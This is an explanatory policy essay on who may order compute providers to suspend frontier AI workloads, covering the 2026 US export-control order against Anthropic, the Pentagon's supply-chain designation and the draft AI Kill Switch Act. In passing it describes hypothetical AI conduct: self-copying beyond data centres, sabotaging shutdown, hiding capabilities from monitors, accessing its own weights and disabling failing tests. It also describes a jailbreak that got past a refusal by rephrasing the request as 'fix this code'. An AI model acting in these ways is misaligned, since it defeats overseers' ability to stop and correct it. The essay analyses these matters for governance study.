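# Who may order a compute provider to suspend a frontier AI workload

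## What suspending an AI workload involves, and who might order it

A frontier AI workload is a computing job that trains or runs one of the most capable AI models. These models need many thousands of specialised chips, which the developer (the company that builds the model and usually operates it) often rents from someone else. Suspending a workload means reversibly stopping it or cutting off access to it. The developer ordinarily decides when its jobs start and stop.

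Suppose a model is breaking into other companies' computers, and its developer thinks the reports are wrong, cannot be reached, or has tried to stop the model and cannot (this last case is usually called loss of control). The machines belong to a compute provider, a company that operates, for customers or for itself, the data centres and chips used to train and run AI models. The provider's engineers could end the job, but someone has to decide that they should. The triggering authority is the person or body whose decision obliges or permits the provider to suspend the workload.

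### Where a stop can fall

There are four layers at which to stop a model, and each takes down more unrelated work than the one before.

The narrowest option is to close a single user's account with the developer. This is enough when a criminal is using a model to write malware, and it doesn't affect anyone else. It doesn't help when the model itself is misbehaving, or when the developer is running it internally, with no outside user to cut off.

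The next option is to suspend the model service, the connection through which all customers reach a given model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this in June 2026 after a US export-control order (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Such a suspension affects every business that has built the model into its work. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned that a sudden withdrawal could disrupt those businesses overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thought smaller companies were more exposed because they have less money to spread across several models. Withdrawing the service doesn't remove the model's files or the machines, so the developer can keep running a copy for its own research.

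The third layer is the cluster, the group of linked machines that a developer rents. The compute provider can act alone here by revoking the developer's access, which stops everything on those machines, including customer services that share them and any training run in progress. Customers can recover, but with lost work or delays. The Independent Singapore's *Megaspeed customers may restore AI services within minutes* examines the effects an interruption at one Singapore cloud company would have. A team whose training run stops on day six, with its last usable save from day four, must repeat two days of work. Moving the training files elsewhere can take hours or days, and the new provider may have no chips available.

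Cutting off a whole data centre stops every tenant's work, but it requires the least information, because whoever gives the order needs to know only where the dangerous job is running, not which job it is. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge such a shutdown technically fairly simple as long as the AI system is still inside data centres. Someone must first trace the system to particular hardware, for instance through its internet address, which they think could be very difficult or even impossible. If copies have spread to personal computers, they are unsure that any method would work; their ideas for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid. An order to a compute provider is therefore most useful before a model has copied itself elsewhere, and that period may be short.

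### Developer and compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses "compute provider" to mean the legal entity that owns and operates the data centres. The term includes companies that supply computing power only to themselves, but not companies that only sell access to a ready-made model.

In a rented cloud, the developer is one customer among many, so the provider can do without its business and has some reason to protect its other customers from it. In an exclusive or very close partnership, the provider's fortunes depend on the developer's progress. The paper's examples, from early 2024, were Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. In the last arrangement, the developer owns its data centres, as Google does, so the same company receives an order whether it is addressed to the provider or the developer.

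Heim and colleagues think that in the second and third arrangements the two sides have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports to government. They suggest more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for compute providers, and they would not let a company escape the rules by labelling its computing "internal". These measures might improve the information that reaches a government, but where one company holds both roles, there would still be no independent party able to suspend the workload, and an authority would have to rely on the company to obey.

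When the developer and the compute provider are separate companies, it matters which one receives the order. A developer knows which machines run which model, so it can slow a model down or withdraw one version while leaving the rest alone. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). But an order to a developer works only if the developer can be reached, is willing to comply and still controls its model.

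An order to a compute provider presumes none of this, but it is less precise. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible and note that providers do it routinely. They judged that, in 2024, a provider could not stop one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider ordered to stop a model would probably have to suspend the customer's whole account, unless someone could identify the machines running it.

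### What a compute provider can see

Providers already collect a good deal of data to bill customers and maintain their machines. They know which chips a customer has rented and for how long, how much power the cluster draws, and how much data moves between machines and out to the internet. Some also record how busy each chip is. They do not normally see the customer's code, training data or model. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can probably use the data they collect to establish a job's type (mainly, whether it trains a new model or runs a finished one) and how much compute it has used.

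Estimating the amount of computation is mostly a matter of multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed they reach, and the hours they run. By the paper's rough estimate, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size at which a US executive order then required a report, needs about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. Very few customers rent on that scale, so a provider can tell which ones to watch. The calculation gives an upper limit on the size of any one job, since the customer may have split the machines among several.

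Identifying the type of job depends on patterns of activity. A large training run keeps its chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic among the machines and little to the outside world. In one line of research, software was 95% accurate at telling AI workloads apart across ten model designs, using a public set of more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues are cautious about such results because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and because a 5% error rate may be far too high if each error can mean a false report to a regulator. Two years later, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) still found no systematic test of such software against customers who disguise their jobs.

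All this was designed with training rules in mind, and it helps less in an emergency. A model attacking a hospital's network and the same model answering customers' questions are both examples of inference (running a finished model), and they may look much alike to the provider. The provider can find a large job and confirm afterwards that it has stopped, but it generally cannot tell that the job is dangerous, so the developer, a victim or a government agency has to tell it. Confidential computing, which seals a customer's code and data off from the machine's owner, might help by letting a developer prove chosen facts about a job without revealing the rest, though in 2024 nobody had fully validated it for this purpose.

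### Compute providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues (2024) built a larger argument on providers' limited view of customers' jobs, and most later discussion of compute providers as intermediaries of regulation starts from it. They extended an earlier proposal by Egan and Heim, summarised in *Beyond Training* (2026), that providers should check the identity of customers who buy compute for advanced AI, much as banks check theirs. They proposed four tasks for providers: protecting models from theft, keeping records of use, verifying what customers report, and enforcing rules by restricting access. The case for this is largely practical, because there are few providers, each tends to serve several developers, and chips can be counted and are hard to hide. Airlines and banks already do comparable work for governments.

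Enforcement seems the least developed of the four. One example is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, which means acting against a single model. The paper elsewhere rates this as not yet possible without reading a customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues also found no explicit US authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that might later be used maliciously, and existing powers did not cover risks from models developed in the US. They called for new powers with an appeal process, and for agreed channels between providers and regulators.

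A new order revoked Executive Order 14110, the paper's case study, in January 2025. Ansari still counts it as proof that governments can run a reporting scheme for cloud companies, and he rates the monitoring of billing data as deployable today. He identifies gaps where companies own their machines and where customers spread their work over several providers or countries. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a May 2026 paper, examines the related worry that newer methods could let a developer train a frontier model on scattered hardware, so that no single provider might see the whole job. *Beyond Training* extends the intermediary role to inference, the stage when people use a finished model and any harm from it occurs. It also reports the objection, which seems hard to answer, that once a developer publishes a capable model's files, people can run it in so many places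 that a few cloud companies no longer control access.

In November 2026 compute providers acquired a new legal role in the United States, for a different purpose, when the Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a licence above a set amount of computing power when the users are Chinese or come from certain other countries, and companies already providing such access have 90 days to obtain one (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside export control, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and its support for a separate bill on the subject suggests that it doubted its own authority. One cloud executive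 complained to the Financial Times that no one knew how to apply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. Because the rule depends on who the customer is and works over months, it offers little to an official who wants a workload stopped the same day.

### The candidates, and how to judge them

Several kinds of authority might give that order:

- National-security officials can use powers made for other purposes, such as the export controls behind the June 2026 order to Anthropic.
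- A government department could receive a dedicated power, as US Homeland Security would under the AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in a House committee in late November 2026 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
- A minister could hold a last-resort power, meaning a statutory power to direct a company in an emergency when ordinary measures will not do.
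- A regulator could act under a standing law such as the EU AI Act, which already places extra duties on developers of the largest models.
- An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks, may know most about a model but usually has no power to give orders.
- A court could grant an ex parte order, that is, an order at one side's request before the other side has had a hearing.
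- The compute provider could decide for itself, under its terms of service.

Any of them can err by leaving a workload running when it needed stopping, or by suspending one when no danger justified it. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent, and *C* the harm done by stopping a harmless job. Stopping does less expected harm than waiting when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. If *H* is 99 times *C*, that is true for any probability above 1%, so an official who fears a catastrophe should accept many false alarms. A stop at a narrower layer makes *C* smaller and so requires less evidence. Once the model has copied itself elsewhere, *H* may be close to zero, in which case even strong evidence of danger doesn't justify much disruption at the original data centre.

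The arithmetic assumes that whoever does it is honest and competent. *Government Intervention in Extremis*, a Carnegie Endowment brief on governments stepping in to run cloud services during a crisis, warns that governments may intervene for political ends, or prolong an outage because they do not understand the systems. The brief also found it unclear what would trigger an intervention, which agency would lead it and when it would end.

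Four questions apply to each candidate. How long would it take to stop a workload after the first sign of trouble? Whose knowledge does it rely on, given that the provider cannot see the danger and the developer may dispute it? Who is it accountable to, and can anyone reverse its order quickly, through judicial review (a court's examination of whether an official decision was lawful) or a faster route? And how could its power be misused? A body close to the industry may fail to act when it should because the companies it oversees have swayed its decisions in their favor, a problem critics of regulators call capture. A government with a grievance against a developer may judge a harmless workload to be dangerous.

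## National-security officials: the US actions against Anthropic in 2026

National-security officials have already forced frontier models offline once, in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Congress did not have misbehaving AI systems in mind when it created either power. Officials did not address either action to a compute provider, though the Pentagon's first announcement could have affected several.

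### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and ran behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking and other dangerous work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), went only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence.

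Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that its researchers had found in Fable. At least five other companies called that evening and the next morning. According to a Politico account relayed by Digital Today, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others held an emergency meeting. They tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who took the call after about 75 minutes.

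One official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. After the deadline passed, a letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., about a day after Amazon's first call.

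News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that, until further notice, it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either of two models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

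Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. That seems to have been the aim. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's running account of the affair, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that, on a call that evening, Amodei told Lutnick the company could not offer the model on these terms, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

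Restoring access took 19 days. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. Britain asked for an exemption for its own nationals and companies, and the administration refused. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), Lutnick sent a letter on June 26 that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions and to its own foreign staff, but did not mention Fable 5. By then Anthropic was training a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

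### Whether the cloud companies received an order

Several cloud companies were reselling these models when the letter arrived. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered Fable 5 through two services, as AWS (2026) had announced days before. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry service and GitHub Copilot lost the model at the same time as Amazon's customers.

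Amazon cut off access at Anthropic's request. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves the notice from Amazon's status page, which said that Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access for all users in all regions to support compliance with the government's directive. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried the same wording. None of the reporting describes a government order to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Access was also restored through Anthropic, which said it would re-enable the cloud services as quickly as it could. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on one of Amazon's services on July 1.

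It is less clear whether the directive would have bound a cloud company that ignored Anthropic's request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warned that compliance duties could extend to companies whose systems pass requests to a controlled model. It told clients to check whether any provider was still routing traffic to the two models through "secondary platforms". Nobody tested this, because the cloud companies did as Anthropic asked.

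The order also restricted only who could use the models. It did not require Anthropic to stop a machine, end a training run or delete a file. American employees could lawfully have kept running Mythos 5 on rented hardware throughout. The stop applied at the model-service layer, and it worked because the developer could be reached, controlled its model and was willing to comply.

### Export control as a stopping power

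The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports, which its Bureau of Industry and Security does through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods and "technology", meaning information needed to develop or use controlled items. The bureau usually makes a new restriction by publishing a rule and taking comments. The regulations also let it act faster by sending what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The action against Anthropic was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

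Such a letter still needs a legal ground, and Lutnick gave two. The first was a regulation on exports for military-intelligence use by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this choice odd, because the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The second was a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice that the same provision requires, and if not, what entitled it to skip them.

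The harder problem is whether anything was exported. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Handing over a model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power can use to run it, would probably qualify. But Fable users never receive the weights. They send prompts over the internet to a model on a server and get text back.

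The Harvard Law Review essay explains why that exchange is probably not a release. The bureau wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can, with enough effort, recover human-readable source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export control to foreign remote access, which Rozenshtein observes would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

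Commerce could reply in two ways. It could point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so that access gradually gives the technology away. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But if laborious extraction doesn't turn object code into a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should do so for model access. Commerce could also argue that some answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. This avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer, but the letter covered whole models and specified no category of output. This reply would also justify a blanket ban only if Anthropic's filters let such answers through, which was the fact in dispute.

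Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The Harvard Law Review essay, written later with the text of the letter available, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay's judgment seems to me the right reading of the regulations. The backing is weak for applying the order to ordinary remote users, who were the people it affected.

An executive order on AI that Trump had signed ten days earlier does not say who may halt a deployed model, and it expressly declines to require approval before release (Perez 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Anthropic complied with the controls and did not sue. Mowshowitz guessed that the company would win if a judge ruled on the merits, but he expected the government to argue first that the export-control statute kept the case out of court, and he thought a lawsuit would end any chance of a political settlement. A customer,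 Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

### A serious bypass or a narrow one

The government published no findings, so its case comes from officials and their allies. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company first said there was no real issue. Relations were already poor. The White House said it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had revoked that access without needing a threat.

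Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow trick, which exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It said that the US government, Britain's AI safety institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem.

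Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report at the time. She said the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws, along with code in which they had planted flaws, and asked for a security review. Fable refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris thinks defenders need AI models to do this kind of work.

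Anthropic's later tests support her, although in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement did not mention. Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable prevented very little harm, because an attacker could immediately use another model.

This evidence is limited because Anthropic ran the comparisons and gave Moussouris the report. A harmless demonstration also doesn't prove that the same trick would fail on something worse. Mowshowitz proposed taking real, unpatched code that Mythos could break into and weaker models could not, and testing whether the trick gets Fable to produce an attack. Without such a result from the government, the narrow account seems much better supported. Mowshowitz thought the alarm baseless, but still thought Anthropic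 should have taken the model down while it contested the request.

### Amazon's part in the warning

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to the Financial Times. It also resells Anthropic's models and is one of its compute providers. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that Amazon's researchers found the bypass while stress-testing the new release.

Accounts conflict on what Amazon did next. Axios reported that chief executive Andy Jassy called Bessent on Thursday to say that Mythos and Fable could be jailbroken. The Financial Times reported that he spoke to officials on Friday about frontier models in general. An anonymous source told Mowshowitz that the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

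Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, stood to lose from a shutdown, so it is less likely to have raised the alarm purely out of self-interest, though its extensive government business also gave it reasons to please the White House. Amazon reported its partner, whereas the usual worry about close partnerships between developers and compute providers is that they will hide problems together. It found the problem by prompting the model, as any customer could, and the billing and machine data that providers collect played no reported part. Whatever Amazon meant to convey, its warning reached the decision-makers through a phone call between senior executives and officials, with a technical report that outsiders could not check.

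### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The earlier dispute was about Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the Pentagon's classified networks, but it would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

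On February 27 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (whose department now calls itself the Department of War) announced that they were cutting off Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), over the following days they designated the company a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned all defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

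Taken literally, that last ban would have reached Anthropic's compute providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and renting machines to Anthropic is doing business with it. Each company would have had to choose between keeping Anthropic as a customer and keeping its own military contracts. A developer that loses its cloud suppliers cannot train models or serve customers, so the government could have stopped all of Anthropic's rented workloads this way without ordering anyone to suspend them.

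The Justice Department retreated from that reading in court. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, it conceded that the designation would not apply where Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon job, and that contractors could keep using Claude for their other work. On those terms, a cloud company could keep renting machines to Anthropic. But the department made these concessions only after Anthropic sued, and until then a cautious supplier had only the announcement to rely on.

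The Pentagon relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713 of the procurement code, which comes from a 2018 law on supply-chain security, covers that kind of risk from "any person".

| Date in 2026 | Court | Power at issue | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
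| March 26 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Section 3252 and the wider ban | Blocks them for the time being |
| April 8 | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Section 4713 | Declines to pause the designation |
| August 27 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Section 3252 and the wider ban | Rules for Anthropic and sets the designation aside |
| September 25 | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Section 4713 | Upholds the designation, 2–1 |

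Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held that a company openly enforcing the limits in its contract is not an adversary engaged in sabotage. She called the administrative record, the evidence officials had acted on, "slim".

The D.C. Circuit applied a broader definition from section 4713, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product's design or operation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority found that training Claude to decline certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority's reading seems very broad, since every major developer trains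 its models to refuse some requests.

Both final rulings stand. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and forbidding contractors to use it in defence work, but the decision does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review, and Axios expected the government to appeal the August ruling.

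### The evidence on retaliation

The Pentagon's stated reason was reliability. In his formal determination of March 3, Hegseth found that keeping Claude in military systems posed a significant risk and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the Washington majority, accepted that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary.

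Judge Lin found a different motive, writing that the actions came from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising the government. The breadth of the February announcement supports her. A fear that Claude might fail on the battlefield is a reason to remove it from military systems, but not to forbid a defence contractor to deal with Anthropic on civilian work. The Washington court rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, though its judges said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the San Francisco case. The evidence of retaliation is therefore strong for the wider ban. The narrower exclusion from military systems also has an ordinary explanation, which one court has accepted.

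It is less clear whether the June order was meant to punish Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated it, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities, and one official complained to Axios that Anthropic had "screwed" the people who gave it another chance. But several companies besides Amazon had raised the alarm. Officials said that no other model passed the threshold Mythos had set, and a White House official said the order was completely unrelated to the Pentagon dispute. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that later in June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Haste and ill feeling explain the order at least as well as a plan to punish the company.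 An official who already distrusts a developer needs less evidence to believe the worst of it, and this power lets that official act without anyone else's agreement.

### Sanctions and the prosecutor's email

Economic sanctions are the only tool in this group that acts directly on a compute provider. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury can name a person or organisation with whom American companies may no longer do business. Chavez (2026) stresses in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that such an order overrides any contract. A cloud company must drop a customer the Treasury has named, whatever that customer is running.

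The best-known case is disputed. The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan then reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email account. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to disconnect him. It later corrected that testimony, after reporting indicated that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose Microsoft's service entirely.

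If that reporting is right, the sanction named one man, but the provider feared breaking it, which put a whole institution's email at risk. Not knowing who acted is also a problem, because someone who has lost a service needs to know whether to challenge the government, the provider or their employer. Chavez wants the US government to state openly which authority it is using, so that nobody can present a government cut-off as a company enforcing its own rules.

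Sanctions would work better against a foreign developer renting American machines than against an American developer. The act covers dealings in which a foreign national has an interest. It also exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's outputs, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Sanctions apply to named people and organisations, so a provider would have to close the developer's whole account even if only one model was dangerous.

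### Speed, secrecy, breadth and review

The June letter required no hearing or published finding, and most of the day before it was spent on phone calls. With a willing developer, officials could probably get a model withdrawn within an hour or two. In a loss of control, they would have to write to the compute provider instead. That would work much less well, because the letter could only forbid an export, and a model running on American machines and attacking an American hospital may involve no export at all. The US government's fastest power therefore doesn't seem to clearly apply in the emergency where an order to the provider matters most.

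Secrecy helped the government act before anyone could object, but it also left outsiders unable to judge whether the danger was real. The public learned of the order because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained the letter. A developer more concerned with staying on good terms with officials might have attributed the withdrawal to maintenance. The four members of Congress were still asking six days later who in the administration could decide to restore access, and by what criteria.

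The order was broad because it relied on export law, which classifies people by nationality. Nationality had little to do with the alleged danger, since an American criminal could type "fix this code" as easily as a foreign one. The order also covered Mythos 5, so vetted organisations lost a tool they were using to find and repair flaws. Chavez suggests that when the government restricts a capability, it should have to justify the restriction's scope and choose the narrowest form that would work. In June, that might have meant pausing Fable for a day while the two sides examined Amazon's report.

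The courts moved much more slowly. Judge Lin took a month to block the Pentagon's wider ban and six months to set it aside. The Washington judges accepted in April that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by MeriTalk, against the needs of a military at war. They left the designation in force for the five months they took to decide. No court ruled on the June order during the 18 days it lasted.

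The dispute ended through negotiation. Anthropic built a new classifier and promised the government earlier access to future models, technical staff to work beside government testers, and a share of computing power for government research. Some of those promises may well improve safety, but Anthropic made them while its best products were offline at the government's discretion. Other developers could see the consequences of a refusal. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House."

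## The AI Kill Switch Act: a shutdown power for US Homeland Security

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026, six weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline. They complain in their press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" for the June shutdown.

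The version of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is a draft dated July 13. The official U.S. Congress record of the introduced version has the same long title, and the draft's figures and deadlines match those in *AI Kill Switch Act*, a summary of H.R. 9917 by the tracking service PRIA. The introduced version may still differ from the draft in individual phrases, which matters where an argument depends on two or three words.

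### Who decides, and over which companies

The Secretary would act through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps defend government networks and infrastructure against hackers. Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement.

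The order goes to a "covered entity". A company must meet three conditions to be one:

- It operates a covered AI system, or a product that contains one.
- It offers that system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Act covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Heim and colleagues' example training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes roughly 130 million chip-hours, so it would pass that threshold at any rental price above 77 cents per chip-hour.

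The revenue condition is poorly suited to an industry that replaces its models every few months. Fable 5, for instance, earned nothing in 2025. If the condition applies to each model separately, no model could bring its developer under the Act until the calendar year after its launch. If it applies to all of a company's large models together, an established developer would qualify through its older products. CISA could settle which reading applies, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after. Under either reading, the Act would not cover a developer that trains a frontier model for its own research and sells nothing.

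### The four kinds of incident

The Secretary may give an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The draft doesn't specify whether the saboteur must be the AI system or could be a person.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
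- Concealment, by the system, of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires harm, so officials could often act before anyone was hurt. But the threshold is also very low. A coding assistant that disables a failing test instead of fixing the program has arguably pursued a goal its developer did not intend. If that counts, most developers of widely used models would probably have a covered incident at any given time. The main limit on an order would then be the requirement that it be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

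An order may require the company to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the system down. The draft gives these as examples, so the Secretary could also order something milder. A separate passage on the controls companies must build describes graduated measures, such as slowing the model's responses, reducing its compute, disabling one capability, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Disabling one capability would have suited the danger officials alleged in June much better than withdrawing two whole models.

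The sponsors present this graduated response as one of the bill's main features, but the Secretary only has to consider requiring it. CISA could write rules that require no intermediate steps between suspending some accounts and stopping the model for everyone. The power to issue orders would apparently take effect as soon as the bill became law, while the duty to maintain shutdown controls would begin only with those rules, which would be due within 90 days.

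### One order, day by day

Suppose Congress passes the bill this winter. Then, on a Sunday in May 2027, a developer discovers that its model has switched off part of the software monitoring it. The developer reports this on the last day allowed, and Homeland Security orders a suspension the same day.

| Date in 2027 | Step | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, May 23 | The developer becomes aware of the incident | Runs, unless the developer stops it |
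| Monday, June 7, noon | The 15-day reporting period ends; the Secretary consults the two officials and gives the order | Stops |
| Wednesday, June 9, noon | The 48 hours for requesting reconsideration end | Stays off |
| Monday, June 14, noon | The five days for an answer to a last-minute request end; silence counts as refusal | Stays off |
| Friday, August 6 | The 60 days for petitioning the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, end | Stays off |
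| No date set | The court rules | Depends on the ruling |

The order could come quickly, because the draft requires no hearing beforehand and the two consultations could be phone calls. The company must then, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. CISA then checks the company's compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

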